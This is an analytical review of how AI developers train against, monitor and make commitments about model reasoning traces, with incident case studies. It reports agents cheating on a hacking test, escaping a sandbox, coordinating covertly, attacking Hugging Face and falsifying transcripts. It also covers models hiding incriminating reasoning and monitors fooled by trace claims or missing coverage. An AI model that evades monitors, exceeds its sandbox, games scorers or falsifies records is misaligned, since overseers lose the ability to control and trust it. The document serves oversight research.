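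OpenAI had two main reasons for this. Access to the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the model's monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI but described how OpenAI could have lost important evidence even if both findings were correct. In the reviewer's example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marks down only those, which are about 15 in every million attempts (the review says 150 because of an arithmetic error). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect an effect this rare, but the model might still learn not to mention such goals. The reviewer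 estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed admissions of this kind. Even then, a monitor reading the trace would probably still catch a damaging action, but OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model had bad motives.

A rate of 15 in a million could still mean many affected samples if the training contained enough attempts, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one of these had more affected samples than any released model, and the traces did not change substantially in the respects OpenAI examined. The reviewer found this compelling for properties such as how confident a trace sounds, but thought that training might change rare admissions of bad motives at a different speed. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions to its post,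 but the reviewer still thought the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

In September 2026, OpenAI listed withholding reasoning traces from automated graders during reinforcement learning as one of its practices. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that month called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program", although Astra's monitorability had fallen. The training section of the Astra card describes reinforcement learning only in general terms and does not mention whether graders saw the traces, so readers cannot tell from it whether grading contributed to the decline.

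### Anthropic's statements, card by card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was long and had a section on faithfulness, but it did not address whether reasoning traces had influenced the reward. Greenblatt found the omission striking in such a thorough document. He took it as some evidence that Anthropic did train against traces and did not want to disclose it, though he acknowledged that companies often leave things out by default.

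Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, published in October, says that parts of the training process for earlier models could in principle have directly penalised some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning trace, but that this was not the case for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. However, both models were trained earlier on examples that included older models' reasoning, so they may have picked up habits that those penalties produced.

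Anthropic also said in this card that it had no reliable measure of faithfulness, because its best tests depended on models sometimes misbehaving and its recent models did so too rarely. It did not consider faithfulness "load-bearing for safety" at the time.

The November card for Claude Opus 4.5 again omitted the statement about training. Greenblatt pointed out the omission and hoped it was a mistake. On 5 December Anthropic added a statement to the card that reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 had included no rewards or penalties based on the content of its reasoning text. The caveat about older models' reasoning applied here too.

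The Opus 4.5 card also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on reasoning that an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5 had written for mathematical problems, and another on paraphrases of that reasoning by an older Claude model. The copies scored about equally well on competition mathematics, so Anthropic concluded that a person could very likely understand most of the information the model relied on. The result is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, at least in mathematics, but the experiment would not detect a model that had learned to leave out incriminating thoughts, as the models in Baker's experiments did.

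Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several accidents that later came to light. Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning traces to the training signal, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. It reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In April 2026, it disclosed a different error in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. That error had exposed traces in about 8% of episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

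The Opus 4.6 card therefore understated the exposure several hundredfold, presumably because Anthropic had not yet noticed the larger error. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's statements about Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are also wrong. But a company can deny training on traces in good faith and be mistaken, and Anthropic did not explain in those statements how it had checked.

In a post, Redwood Research suggests checking whether a trace affects the reward by altering the trace, leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, and seeing whether the reward changes. It estimates, in what it admits is speculation, that a few hours' work would have uncovered the error in the 4.6 models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable safeguard before Mythos Preview. In the same post, it praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. OpenAI later disclosed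 its own accident, so even specialists had guessed wrong.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is little public evidence about the other Western developers. Greenblatt found no statement from Google DeepMind or xAI, and did not include Meta in the comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind show in their work on conflicting rewards that they understand the danger, but they do not discuss how Google trains Gemini.

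Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), giving METR the kind of access that could help show whether a developer trains on reasoning traces. But METR's published summary does not discuss such training, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. xAI did not take part. The positions of Google, Meta and xAI in October 2026 remain unclear, which is a weaker finding than a refusal to answer.

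How suspicious should a reader be of a missing statement? It depends on how often a company with nothing to hide would leave it out. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that a developer trained on traces. Suppose also that developers who did so stay silent 90% of the time, and that those who did not stay silent 70% of the time, because few companies discuss the subject at all. Silence then raises the suspicion only slightly, to 36%:

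(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36

Now suppose the developer has made the statement for its previous models, so that an innocent omission is less likely, say 10%. The same silence raises the suspicion to 79%:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

These percentages are invented, but they show why the gap in the Opus 4.5 card deserved more attention than silence from Google DeepMind or xAI. They also show the risk of reading too much into that gap. Anthropic had made the earlier statement in only one card, which hardly establishes a habit, so 10% is probably too low. By Anthropic's own account, the innocent explanation was correct for both Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

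### What a careful denial leaves open

A developer's published denial needs as much scrutiny as the absence of one, because its wording can leave out some kinds of training pressure. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI gave an assurance that there had been "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. The word "direct" means that the assurance doesn't cover indirect pressure. Because "to hide" describes a purpose, a developer that rewarded polite or short traces for some other reason could also truthfully give this assurance, whatever the effect on the traces. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.5 is stricter because it rules out any reward or penalty based on content, but it still leaves room for a penalty on length, which would not obviously count as content.

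Training on the answer also puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning trace. In the post on Anthropic's accidents, one of Redwood's authors guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning in traces than OpenAI's do, and he attributes this largely to that indirect pressure. If he is right, the accidents were a minor cause, and stopping them would not solve the problem. The reviewer of OpenAI's accident also thought it a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on traces.

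Training could also shape traces without a grader that reads them. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a developer monitors training for reward hacks and fixes the flaws it finds, this could put evolutionary pressure on traces over many runs. Because the developer fixes the hacks that a model describes openly, the hacks that keep earning rewards are the ones it never mentions. Traces could slowly become less informative, even though the developer could truthfully say it never rewarded or penalised one.

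Greenblatt has asked companies to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge these risks. If that would give away trade secrets, he suggests they show the information to an independent body such as METR, which could publish its conclusions.

### Whether protecting traces shows that a developer values them

Judging by Baker's results, a developer that keeps traces out of the reward gives up some task performance and one way of suppressing bad behaviour. A company with no interest in reading honest traces would have little reason to accept those losses. OpenAI's search of its old training runs is better evidence than a sentence in a system card, because the search took work and the company published the result even though it was embarrassing.

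But a company might protect traces for research, for finding faults in its training or for interpreting safety tests, without monitoring any deployed agents. Anthropic reported protecting the traces of Haiku 4.5 while stating that its safety did not depend on their faithfulness. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's later risk report also relied little on monitorability, and says this is why protecting traces was not a top priority there. OpenAI gives monitoring a much larger place in its safety strategy, yet its graders still saw traces. Protecting traces is moderate evidence that a developer wants to be able to rely on them, but it is no stronger than a stated intention as evidence that anyone is reading them.

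## What safety frameworks promise and what companies say they run

A safety framework can promise trace monitoring, while a company's blog posts, safety reports and survey answers may describe monitors it already runs. Readers can easily mistake a promise for a description of an existing monitor, particularly when both statements use the word "monitoring".

Safety frameworks have said little about reasoning traces. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the evaluator METR, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but not Mistral. None of its nine headings, which include capability thresholds, the security of model weights and accountability, is trace monitoring. All twelve companies promise some safeguards for deployment, but METR defines these as measures against unauthorised use of a model's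 dangerous capabilities, which covers people misusing a model but not a model misbehaving by itself. Individual frameworks may still mention traces, as OpenAI's already did in an appendix. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all issued new versions since METR's comparison.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model that would cause harm without a user directing it.

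Under Appendix C.2, OpenAI must establish one or more of five claims to argue that a misaligned model is safe enough: that the model cannot carry out a harmful task alone, that it reliably applies human values, that it reliably follows instructions, that human and AI oversight would stop it, or that the system around it gives it no means of doing harm. Reasoning traces appear only under the oversight claim, where one of four potential safeguards is "Model's reasoning is provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review".

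In this item, people read the traces. The AI monitor in the same list "supervises agent actions", so OpenAI's examples do not include an AI monitor that reads traces, although the company now says it runs one. The item also requires faithful reasoning, a stricter standard than the monitorability OpenAI now measures. The company calls all these safeguards illustrative and says many of the techniques need further research. OpenAI could meet the requirement without reading any traces, for example by showing that an agent's permissions are too narrow for it to do severe damage.

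Once a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. It is concerned that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring services could undermine its ability to track every other risk. High capability in the other two categories does not trigger this requirement. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse, and its examples of usage monitoring include users' requests, the model's responses and patterns of use, but don't mention reasoning traces. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls. A model could therefore be as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a highly capable mid-career engineer, and so be well placed to sabotage their work, without that capability triggering the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI proposes requiring a report on such safeguards if the model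 could also act autonomously for long periods.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that OpenAI asks only for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which tells a reader almost nothing about the level of assurance required. The objection is fair to the published text. OpenAI suggests testing its oversight against deliberately adversarial agents and wants monitors to catch a high share of harmful behaviour, but it gives no figure. It may have figures internally, since it says that its process includes setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. For any model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards it has implemented, which could show whether they include trace monitoring, but it may redact or summarise that information.

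The appendix is least helpful for the most capable models, because its examples are for the High level. For Critical capability in any category, version 2 commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It released the model the following month. Readers cannot learn from Appendix C.2 what part traces played in the safeguards for that release.

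In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the new document is its official framework under the Californian law, which, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks.

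In this second framework, OpenAI mentions traces only when it describes how dangerous a model might be. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, "including the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". A model in the third tier is stealthy enough that monitoring it and its traces cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. To place a model in one of them, it would need the kind of evidence it published for Astra, on how well the model controls its trace and how often it evades monitors.

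OpenAI's section on safeguards in the same document mentions classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations after launch, but not traces. OpenAI treats evasion of trace monitoring as a sign of danger, so it presumably expects to use such monitoring, but it does not commit to doing so there. It does say that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If OpenAI depends on reading traces, one of those conditions should be that the traces become unreadable. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the conditions.

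### Google's conditional promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific trigger for trace monitoring. Version 3.1 appeared in April, and Google DeepMind's web page on the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, still listed that version in late July. The framework sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model crosses when it can discover enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

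Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, taking account of high-risk internal deployments. In these, employees use a model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google promises to apply additional safeguards, "such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments", if the risk from internal deployment is unacceptable without them.

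If a Google engineer asks the coding agent to repair a failing function in a photo app, the deployment is probably not high-risk, and the promise does not apply. If the function belongs to the system that controls access to Google's servers, the deployment may well be high-risk. Even then, Google would monitor the trace under the policy only if it found that the model had crossed the threshold, judged the risk unacceptable as things stand, and chose monitoring over other safeguards, such as limiting what the agent can access. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It could therefore follow the whole policy without ever reading the agent's trace.

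The promise also doesn't cover training. Google requires the remaining misalignment risk to be acceptable before it releases a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, but not before it develops the model further. The framework adds a safety case at higher thresholds, for models that substantially speed up AI progress or could replace whole research teams, but doesn't name trace monitoring again there.

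Traces appear once more, in the glossary, where Google lists "input/output/chain-of-thought monitoring" among the measures that its deployment safeguards "may include". The definition also covers external deployments, so this is the closest Google comes to connecting traces with customer traffic, but the wording does not commit Google to monitoring them.

### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Anthropic's main promise on monitoring covers more activities than OpenAI's or Google's but is less clear about what the monitor reads. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, Anthropic sets a threshold for models that automate research in key domains. For that threshold, it promises to "achieve an 'eyes on everything' state for internal AI development". It intends to collect logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI analyse them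 for security threats, training processes or data that conflict with its published principles, and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

The wording refers to logs and does not mention reasoning traces. A log of the coding agent's session could fit the promise whether it contained everything the agent wrote while working, including "Let's hack", or only its commands and the results. Anthropic also gets to decide which activities count as "critical". According to the Future of Life Institute, the policy includes more stringent controls, such as dividing up internal access and restricting who can modify a model, only as recommendations to the whole industry.

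Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and it acknowledges that capable systems could deceive people or obscure evidence. The same concern would apply to an AI that analyses logs. Adding reasoning traces would give the AI more evidence to analyse, but the company would still have to trust its analysis.

The Future of Life Institute quotes Meta's promise, in version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, to assess regularly whether internal use of its models could lead to catastrophe. Meta says it will describe the evidence in a report that relies particularly on monitoring and on tests tied to internal threats. It doesn't say in this passage what it monitors, and it promises summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate", so outsiders might never see them. Version 2 also adds loss of control as a risk, but the institute notes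 that Meta doesn't directly connect its promise on internal use with misaligned models.

The institute found no public plan from xAI or Mistral for monitoring internal deployment. xAI does have a Risk Management Framework, dated August 2025, that covers malicious use and loss of control. As quoted by METR, it describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize", wording that would weaken even an explicit reference to reasoning traces. Mistral has not published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

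| Developer and framework | Traces named? | What triggers the safeguard | Activity covered | Said to be running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Yes, in an illustrative safeguard | High cybersecurity capability | Large-scale internal deployment | Yes, in separate statements about internal coding agents |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but only in descriptions of dangerous models | No trigger for trace monitoring | None specified for traces | No trace monitor described |
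| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Yes, as an example | Stealth threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | High-risk internal deployment | No trace monitor described |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Not in the promise quoted above, which refers to logs | Automated research in key domains | Critical AI-development activities | Policy "substantially implemented"; no detail on traces |
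| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 | Not in the promise quoted above, which refers to monitoring | None; assessments are regular | Internal use | Framework "substantially implemented"; no detail on traces |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No internal monitoring plan found | None found | None found | No claim found |
| Mistral, no full framework | No internal monitoring plan found | None found | None found | No claim found |

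The entries for Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral are based largely on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026, and any of these companies may have changed its policy since then.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI has described a monitor that reads reasoning traces, in a 2026 post and in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. The monitor is a leading reasoning model that runs at maximum reasoning effort and reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents with little delay. It sees every reasoning trace and message, as well as the agent's tool calls and their results. It alerts the company to actions that may conflict with what the user wanted or break internal rules on security and compliance. In its survey answer, which the institute published in full, OpenAI says the system "runs across all standard internal coding agent deployments".

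This statement describes coverage as well as practice, so it belongs to the fourth of the five grades of evidence. The choice of monitor also suggests that OpenAI takes the task seriously, because running a leading model at maximum reasoning effort is expensive. Still, how much the statement shows depends on its exact wording.

"Standard" is the hardest word to interpret because OpenAI does not define it in the survey answer. It presumably covers employees who use the company's usual coding tools, but it may not cover someone who connects an unreleased model to an improvised set of tools for an experiment. OpenAI could also exempt especially sensitive projects without contradicting its answer. It may exclude very little, but trace monitoring was not running during the Hugging Face break-in, so at least some of OpenAI's agents were not covered.

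The term "coding agent" excludes other uses of the same models, such as when a researcher asks a chat assistant to design an experiment or interpret its results. It also excludes agents that search documents, handle messages or operate a web browser, unless OpenAI counts them as coding agents because they also write code. Sabotage of research could start with bad advice in a chat as easily as with a bad edit to a file.

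The phrase "internal deployments" also excludes customers' agents. In the usual sense of "deployment," it excludes training too, even though a model may attempt millions of tasks in training and may first learn to cheat there.

OpenAI could monitor all of its standard coding deployments and still leave most of its models' activity unmonitored. Suppose, with invented figures, that its staff run a million agent sessions in a month, of which 700,000 are standard coding deployments, while training and testing account for another nine million attempts at tasks. A monitor that reads all 700,000 covers 70% of internal agent sessions but only 7% of all the activity in the example, and that share would be smaller if customer use were included. OpenAI publishes none of the figures needed to calculate the actual shares.

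OpenAI says that the monitor "alerts" the company, which suggests detection more than prevention. A low-latency alert could let someone stop an agent partway through a long task, but it would not necessarily stop a single destructive command. OpenAI also describes the alerts as being about actions, with the trace as part of the evidence for judging them. It does not say whether a worrying thought, such as the coding agent's "Let's hack", would raise an alert if no action matched it.

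Internal monitoring also matters before outsiders test a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests had taken place after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. During that period, the company's own monitor is one of the few checks on how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI also told the institute that a model with High cybersecurity capability and the ability to act alone for long periods might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards against that danger. The monitor is a plausible way to meet the requirement, although OpenAI does not say that it relies on reasoning traces to do so.

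By August, OpenAI was also writing about training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to work on strengthening "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards across all stages of the training process". This implies that some form of monitoring already exists, but it doesn't show that a monitor reads the traces of every training run. OpenAI made a more definite promise of wider coverage after the Hugging Face incident.

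### A promise and a practice

OpenAI's statement that its monitor "runs across all standard internal coding agent deployments" is easier to check than Google's promise of safeguards "such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments." OpenAI's statement is false if even one standard coding deployment lacks the monitor, which an auditor with a list of deployments could check. To show that Google had broken its promise, an auditor would have to establish that Google had found the risk unacceptable and then applied no adequate safeguard of any kind. If Google never makes that finding, it hasn't broken its promise even if it runs no monitor.

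Google's promise, however, is more informative about whether the company's decisions depend on trace monitoring. It connects monitoring to a decision, because in the situation it describes Google would not consider the deployment acceptable without extra safeguards. OpenAI's statement establishes that a monitor runs, but not what the company would do if the monitor could no longer read the traces. OpenAI might restrict its coding agents, or it might continue with a monitor that checks only actions. A reader would need both kinds of statement about the same monitor to know that a company reads traces and that its decisions depend on reading them.

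### What the others say is in place

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind chose the highest answer, fully implemented. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and their published answers do not list what was missing. OpenAI chose "Implementation in progress", the lowest answer open to a company with a published framework. Of the four, OpenAI is the only one with a specific public claim about reading traces in this survey.

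These answers are therefore a poor guide to trace monitoring. Google DeepMind said it had in place every safeguard "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". Because its promise on traces is conditional, that statement could be true whether the company has no trace monitor or monitors every internal agent.

Google DeepMind's other statements concern research and testing. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025 that it would work with AISI on techniques for monitoring traces, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon includes tests of monitors that read them. A team that tests monitors on its own codebase could presumably run one there, but Google does not claim in either document that its agents work under such a monitor. In the Argon report, Google also found the model harder to monitor than its earlier ones. If Google ever needs an additional safeguard for a model like Argon,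 trace monitoring, the example in its framework, may therefore provide less protection than it would have when Google wrote the policy.

Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute a vaguer survey answer about its internal safeguards, saying that it takes a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm, the classifier and the use. A classifier is an automated filter that sorts text or behaviour into categories, and it may or may not read reasoning traces. The answer suggests that Anthropic runs several safeguards internally, but the company doesn't identify any of them.

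The survey question offered companies options such as logging all inputs and outputs, analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring with automatic editing of suspicious outputs, but no option mentioned reasoning traces. A company could select every option even if its system read only what its agents do and say. If a company did read every trace, it would have had to volunteer that information, as OpenAI did.

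## What incidents and inside reviews revealed

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a monitor reads every reasoning trace from its standard internal coding agents. In July 2026, agents elsewhere in the company broke into Hugging Face while no such monitor was reading their traces. OpenAI has since published an account of the incident, outside evaluators have read the agents' traces, and Anthropic has tested its own monitors on incidents involving Claude. Because these accounts cover specific events, they reveal gaps that a general description of a company's monitoring can miss.

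### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared software repository, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

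Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about their activity on OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI acknowledges that its trace monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include training runs and tests such as ExploitGym. Its survey answer could therefore have been literally accurate while these agents ran unmonitored. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the gap. Before the incident, OpenAI had published a page saying that it already used trace monitoring to detect misbehaviour in "frontier reasoning models and internal agent deployments". Many readers would have assumed that this covered an unreleased model in a hacking test.

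OpenAI had kept the traces, and after the incident it searched millions of past runs and found warning signs recorded before the test began. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply.

#### Would the monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current trace monitoring had been running in July, it "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and, by OpenAI's timeline, set up their message board about two and a half days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*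 (2026) quotes one agent as writing "We've found other agents!" and reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

But OpenAI is describing a system it expanded after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that trace monitoring offers little practical protection because spotting misbehaviour in one agent's trace is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that just over 50 had found the message board within a few hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flagged all of these and also 1% of 20,000 agents that had done nothing wrong. The security team would have about 250 alerts, 200 of them false. Ranking the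 alerts well by severity could solve this, but OpenAI doesn't say how well its ranking works.

An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Staff might have responded the same way to an alert from a trace monitor, although the agents' own words would have been harder to dismiss than odd network traffic.

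The incident also doesn't show that catching the dangerous actions required reading the traces. OpenAI later ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks certain tool calls before they take effect, on some of the agents' records. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI offers it to customers but was not using it in the test. The break-in is strong evidence that monitoring coverage was missing, but much weaker evidence about what reading the traces would have added, since reviewing actions might have been enough.

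#### The wider coverage OpenAI now promises

OpenAI now aims to monitor traces in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". It says it has already extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations for frontier models. The monitors check the available reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft and other misconduct. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the agents' use of the repository in June would probably have led to a pause.

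In a companion post, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is devoting significantly more computing power to trace monitoring. It now claims to have a monitor running on the training runs and tests that its survey answer left out, which is the third of the five grades of evidence. OpenAI still only intends to cover every workload with tools. It says it is "ramping up" but gives neither a date nor the share covered so far. It also doesn't define "frontier models". A definition based on planned releases would leave out the research model behind most of the attack, which was comparable in scale to Sol but was used by only a small number of staff and never meant for release.

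### What METR could check at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Access to the raw traces let outsiders judge the agents' motives without relying on OpenAI's account.

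The two organisations that examined the incident could not verify the claim that matters most here, that OpenAI's current monitor would have raised the alarm, so it still rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was out of scope.

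OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw trace. OpenAI allowed 30 in public, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers still learn far more about the agents' reasoning from METR's report than from OpenAI's, which contains "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out. One participant in a forum discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator to have editorial independence.

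METR discloses that it took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, but it means that voluntary access can influence what an evaluator publishes even when the company removes nothing.

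Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. METR also estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, so anyone who relies on a monitor needs to know which record it reads.

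According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an investigation could test a claim about a monitor, which was not possible in six days of work on agreed questions.

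### Anthropic's test of its own monitors

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, but it published more about how monitors perform. Its 9 September assessment describes four cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

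Anthropic replayed the first three cases to see which of its monitors would have reacted. Percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions or turns.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that block sandbox escapes | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given |
| Classifiers for misuse in cyberattacks, shown only actions | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
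| Auto mode, which checks proposed actions in Claude Code | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor, shown the trace | About 1% flagged; probably missed | About 50% flagged during the attack | Caught, no rate given |
| Offline monitor, without the trace | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Probably missed |

The new blocking monitors performed best, but Anthropic built them to catch this kind of behaviour, so their success on these cases is little evidence that they would catch the next unexpected one. The misuse classifiers flag so much that Anthropic runs neither them nor auto mode in cybersecurity tests. These tests ordinarily consist of hacking, so a classifier that looks for hacking would stop them.

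The offline monitor, which reviews records later, is the most relevant to traces. It is a Claude Opus 4.8 model with instructions on what to look for, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also to detect unusually reckless actions such as these. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its trace that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the trace and about half when it could not. This real incident matches AISI's simulation, in which a reviewing model missed more violations when it could read the trace.

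The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its trace. The actions alone looked much like the exercise the model was supposed to be doing. On these figures, a developer that ran the monitor twice, once with the trace and once without, would have caught all three incidents, presumably with more false alarms. Anthropic does not report trying this, though it says it is working to make its offline monitoring more robust to such reasoning.

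Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. Their first account, on 30 July, said Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it had been told it was in a simulation. By September the company regretted judging the model's beliefs only by what the model said. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, piece by piece, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading.

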